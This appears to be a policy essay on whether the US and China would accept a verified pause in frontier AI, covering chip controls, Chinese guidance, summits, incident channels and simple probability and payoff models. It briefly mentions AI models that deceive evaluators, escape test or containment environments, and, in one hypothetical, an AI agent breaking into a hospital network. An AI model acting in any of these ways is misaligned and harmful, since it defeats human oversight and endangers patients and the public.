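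A government unwilling to slow down is still somewhat more likely to impose the controls than a willing one, and the controls illustrate the conflict described earlier between resolve and reassurance. The United States could make them more reassuring by offering to relax them in return for inspections. An unwilling government would hesitate to make that offer, because China might accept and the United States would then lose a tool it needed to win.

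Beijing also has to judge how long the rule will last. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether the bureau has the legal power to impose all of it. The bureau had previously said that providing computing power was not an export, and had asked Congress for a law, which has not passed. The rule would be of little use in negotiations if a court struck it down.

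According to Bessent, China has ordered few H200s and is trying to build its own chips, but is probably many years behind. A government preparing for a long race would do this, but so would one that merely feared the next American restriction. Either way, self-reliance would make a pause harder to verify. Inspectors can compare a buyer's declaration with Nvidia's sales records, but if Chinese factories made the chips, China would control the records.

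### China's rules, spending and proposals

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, from a national committee on cybersecurity standards, lists risks that worry American developers: models might improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments. The framework recommends that developers check for safety during training, but Zhao points out that it is only guidance and gives independent evaluators no legal right to ongoing access.

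The framework is better evidence than Xi's remarks in Washington of what Chinese officials believe, because it gives Chinese developers guidance on what to look for. A government that thought these risks imaginary would have little reason to provide it. The framework suggests that some officials put the chance of losing control above zero. It doesn't show whether they put that chance high enough to prefer a joint pause, since even a government unwilling to pause wants AI systems that obey it.

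China's binding rules apply when a company offers generative AI to the public. Regulators can then inspect its training data and algorithms, including the data work before training. Beijing therefore already has a way to inspect its own companies, which it would need to enforce a pause. But these rules might not cover a developer that used a model only to build the next one, and such a model would matter most in a race.

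Chinese state spending is consistent both with a government that would accept a verified slowdown and with one that would not. In January 2025 the state-owned Bank of China announced at least 1 trillion yuan, roughly $140 billion, in financing for the AI industry over five years. A government willing to slow down would also have invested in response to an American build-out. The kinds of projects China chooses may be better evidence of its willingness. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 concentrates on spreading AI through industry and public services. If that were Beijing's main aim, a freeze on developing more advanced models would hinder it less than it would hinder a government set on superintelligence, because existing models could meet many of its needs. But chips and data centres bought for either purpose can be used for the other.

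In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based in Shanghai. If China were willing to accept a verified slowdown, it would want a body that could one day host inspectors, but even if it were unwilling, it would want the body to gain influence over rules that the United States might otherwise write. An offer to let the organisation's staff inspect Chinese data centres would be much stronger evidence of willingness than the proposal.

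### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the first two meetings produced trade and investment agreements and a commitment to communicate better about AI risks. Officials developed the dialogue on AI in talks the weekend before Xi visited Washington.

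| Subject | What the governments have announced | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Exchanges of views on risks and benefits | Any duty to disclose or change anything |
| Incident channel | Agreement in September to set one up | A public definition of an incident |
| Military decisions | Human involvement in major operations, by Bessent's account | A public explanation of how to check |
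| Pace of frontier AI | Nothing | An offer from either side |

The White House and the Chinese Foreign Ministry described the September results in similar terms, except that Trump preferred the phrase "super intelligence". Both said they would establish the incident channel, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) and The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. After the Shenzhen meeting, however, The Straits Times described an agreement in principle to explore such a channel, whose scope and operation were still unclear.

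Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel.

Even a working channel would be weak evidence of willingness to slow down, because two states that prefer racing can still want to avoid an accidental war. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963 and kept building missiles for decades. How a government uses the channel could reveal more. Suppose an AI agent from a Chinese laboratory broke into an American hospital's network, and Beijing reported it before Washington had traced the attack. Washington would then know that Beijing could detect such a failure and was prepared to admit it, both of which would be useful in a pause.

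The understanding on military AI is the most concrete result from Shenzhen, but the public account of it comes mostly from the American side. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent says both leaders agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. The Xinhua account carried by Global Times (2026) reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control, but it doesn't mention military operations. President Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

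Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how the new understanding would work. Compliance would be hard to check. An inspector who watched an officer approve a strike couldn't tell whether the officer had weighed the decision or merely accepted the machine's choice, and engineers could change the software after the inspector left. Both governments also have their own reasons to keep commanders in charge, so keeping their word would show little about whether they would stop a training run.

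Analysts disagree about how far the talks could go. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results may be close to the most the relationship can bear. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, is more hopeful because regular contact between officials and militaries could make the present calm last longer. Zhao also considers the dialogue meaningful but expects competition over chips and models to limit it.

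These judgements are compatible, because an incident channel could work well for years without leading to a slowdown. The next chance to extend the agreements is the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December. Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) reports Trump's statement that Xi will attend.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Several weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case, but only if they are independent. Suppose a Chinese analyst starts by giving the United States a 50 per cent chance of being willing to accept a verified slowdown. The analyst then judges that Trump's refusal to slow down, his refusal to share technology, Bessent's warnings and the remote-access rule are each 1.5 times as likely if the government is unwilling. If the four are independent, the chance that it is willing falls to 16 per cent. If they all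 follow from one decision to protect the American lead, they should count as one piece of evidence, and the chance falls only to 40 per cent.

An American could make the opposite mistake about China. Suppose Xi's remarks, Framework 3.0, the proposed world organisation and China's acceptance of the incident channel are each 1.2 times as likely from a willing government as from an unwilling one. Treating them as independent evidence would raise an estimate of 50 per cent to 67 per cent, just enough for the United States to pause in the base case. But Chinese officials tend to repeat their leader's phrases, so ten speeches about human control may contain no more information than the first. Counting the four signals as one piece of evidence would raise the estimate only to 55 per cent.

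### How far ahead each side thinks it is

The two governments publicise very different estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI. Trump puts it at a year or more. Qi cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which found the best American models only 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese ones, and JPMorgan, which said that Chinese models released in the summer came close to the American frontier.

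These estimates can all be true because they measure different things, so each government can choose the measure that suits it. A 2.7 per cent difference in scores might represent two months of progress or a year, depending on how quickly scores are rising and how close they are to the maximum. Public scores also leave out unreleased models, and the Stanford figure predates the models both countries released in the summer and autumn. Bessent's remark that China is many years behind concerns its chips, which affect how fast it can advance from now on.

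The choice matters because a government's estimate of its chances affects what a pause is worth to it. Suppose both governments value winning at 10, losing at 1 and a disaster at −5, and a race has a 20 per cent chance of ending in disaster. If a government thinks that it would win with probability w when there is no disaster, racing is worth

0.8 × [10w + (1 − w)] − 0.2 × 5 = 7.2w − 0.2.

Suppose a joint pause is worth 6 to the United States, which would stay ahead, and 4 to China, which would stay behind. The United States then prefers the pause if it thinks its chance of winning is below 86 per cent, and China prefers it if it thinks its own chance is below 58 per cent.

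| Each side's estimate of its own chance | Race, for the US | Race, for China | What they prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| US 70%, China 30% | 4.8 | 2.0 | Both prefer the pause |
| US 90%, China 60% | 6.3 | 4.1 | Both prefer the race |

In the second row, the two governments' estimates of their own chances add up to 150 per cent, so at least one government is too optimistic. They have the same goals and the same fear of disaster in both rows, so optimism alone causes the deadlock. Russia and Japan disagreed about their chances in a similar way in 1904.

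If the two governments agreed on the odds, both would prefer the pause when the American chance of winning was between 42 and 86 per cent. Above that range the United States would rather race, and below it China would. This helps to explain two remarks that seem to conflict. Chan says Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more leeway to approve talks. McGuire says China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates talks. A confident leader is freer to talk but may see no need for a limit, and a follower that is catching up may not want to be held in second place.

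Ma's complaint that Americans want to slow down because China is catching up also fits the example. Even if he is right about their motive, the offer may be sincere. As the United States becomes less sure of winning, a joint pause becomes more attractive to it, even if it would comply. But China's progress also makes the pause less attractive to China.

### More than one valuation in each capital

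People within each government disagree, though the analysis so far has given each government a single valuation. Bessent had spoken of differences between the Treasury and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over limits on chips, but he later played them down and said that everyone was following Trump's instructions. BIS is part of Lutnick's department, yet according to the bureau's announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the remote-access rule and directed its release. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

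Trump doesn't fit into either camp. TASR's *Trump nevie, či bude Putin na nadchádzajúcom summite G20 v Miami* (2026) reports him saying that he and other officials worked behind the scenes to bring back Jensen Huang as head of Nvidia, after Huang had resigned over a scandal. So within about ten days, the administration restricted how Nvidia's customers may use its chips and helped to reinstate the company's head. A Chinese analyst who assumed that both acts were part of one strategy would probably be wrong.

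Differences within China are harder to see. The minister of state security describes AI as an arena of great-power rivalry, while the cybersecurity committee warns about models that escape control. The minister's article appeared in a magazine run under China's internet regulator, which had warned on 1 September about frontier models bypassing the closed environments meant to contain them. The two views may belong to separate factions, or the government as a whole may hold both. Chinese AI companies have their own interests. Zhipu and MiniMax are listed on the stock market, and Zhao notes that a company that depends on showing investors growth has reason to release products faster.

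The press reports disputes within the US government within days but rarely reports those within the Chinese government. Beijing can therefore study its rival's factions more closely than Washington can, although it may also overestimate the influence of whichever American official talks most.

If a pause needs the cooperation of several groups, convincing evidence about one of them isn't enough. Suppose Washington is 70 per cent sure that Xi would keep a pause, and 70 per cent sure that, if he did, his security services would not run a secret project without telling him. It is then only 49 per cent sure that China as a whole would keep the pause, well below the 67 per cent needed in the base case. Better relations with Xi can raise only the first figure. Washington would need inspectors to raise the second.

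In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that their countries would never have a problem as long as the two of them were in charge. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University thought the Republicans' losses in the midterm elections had not changed Trump's basic approach to China, but Zhu Feng of Nanjing University warned that anti-China feeling could revive in Washington. Trump's term ends in January 2029, the year of the U.S.-China agreement imagined in Plan A, so what Beijing has learned about his intentions may be out of date by then. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University argues that summits become valuable when they build enough institutional capacity that presidents don't have to step into every dispute.
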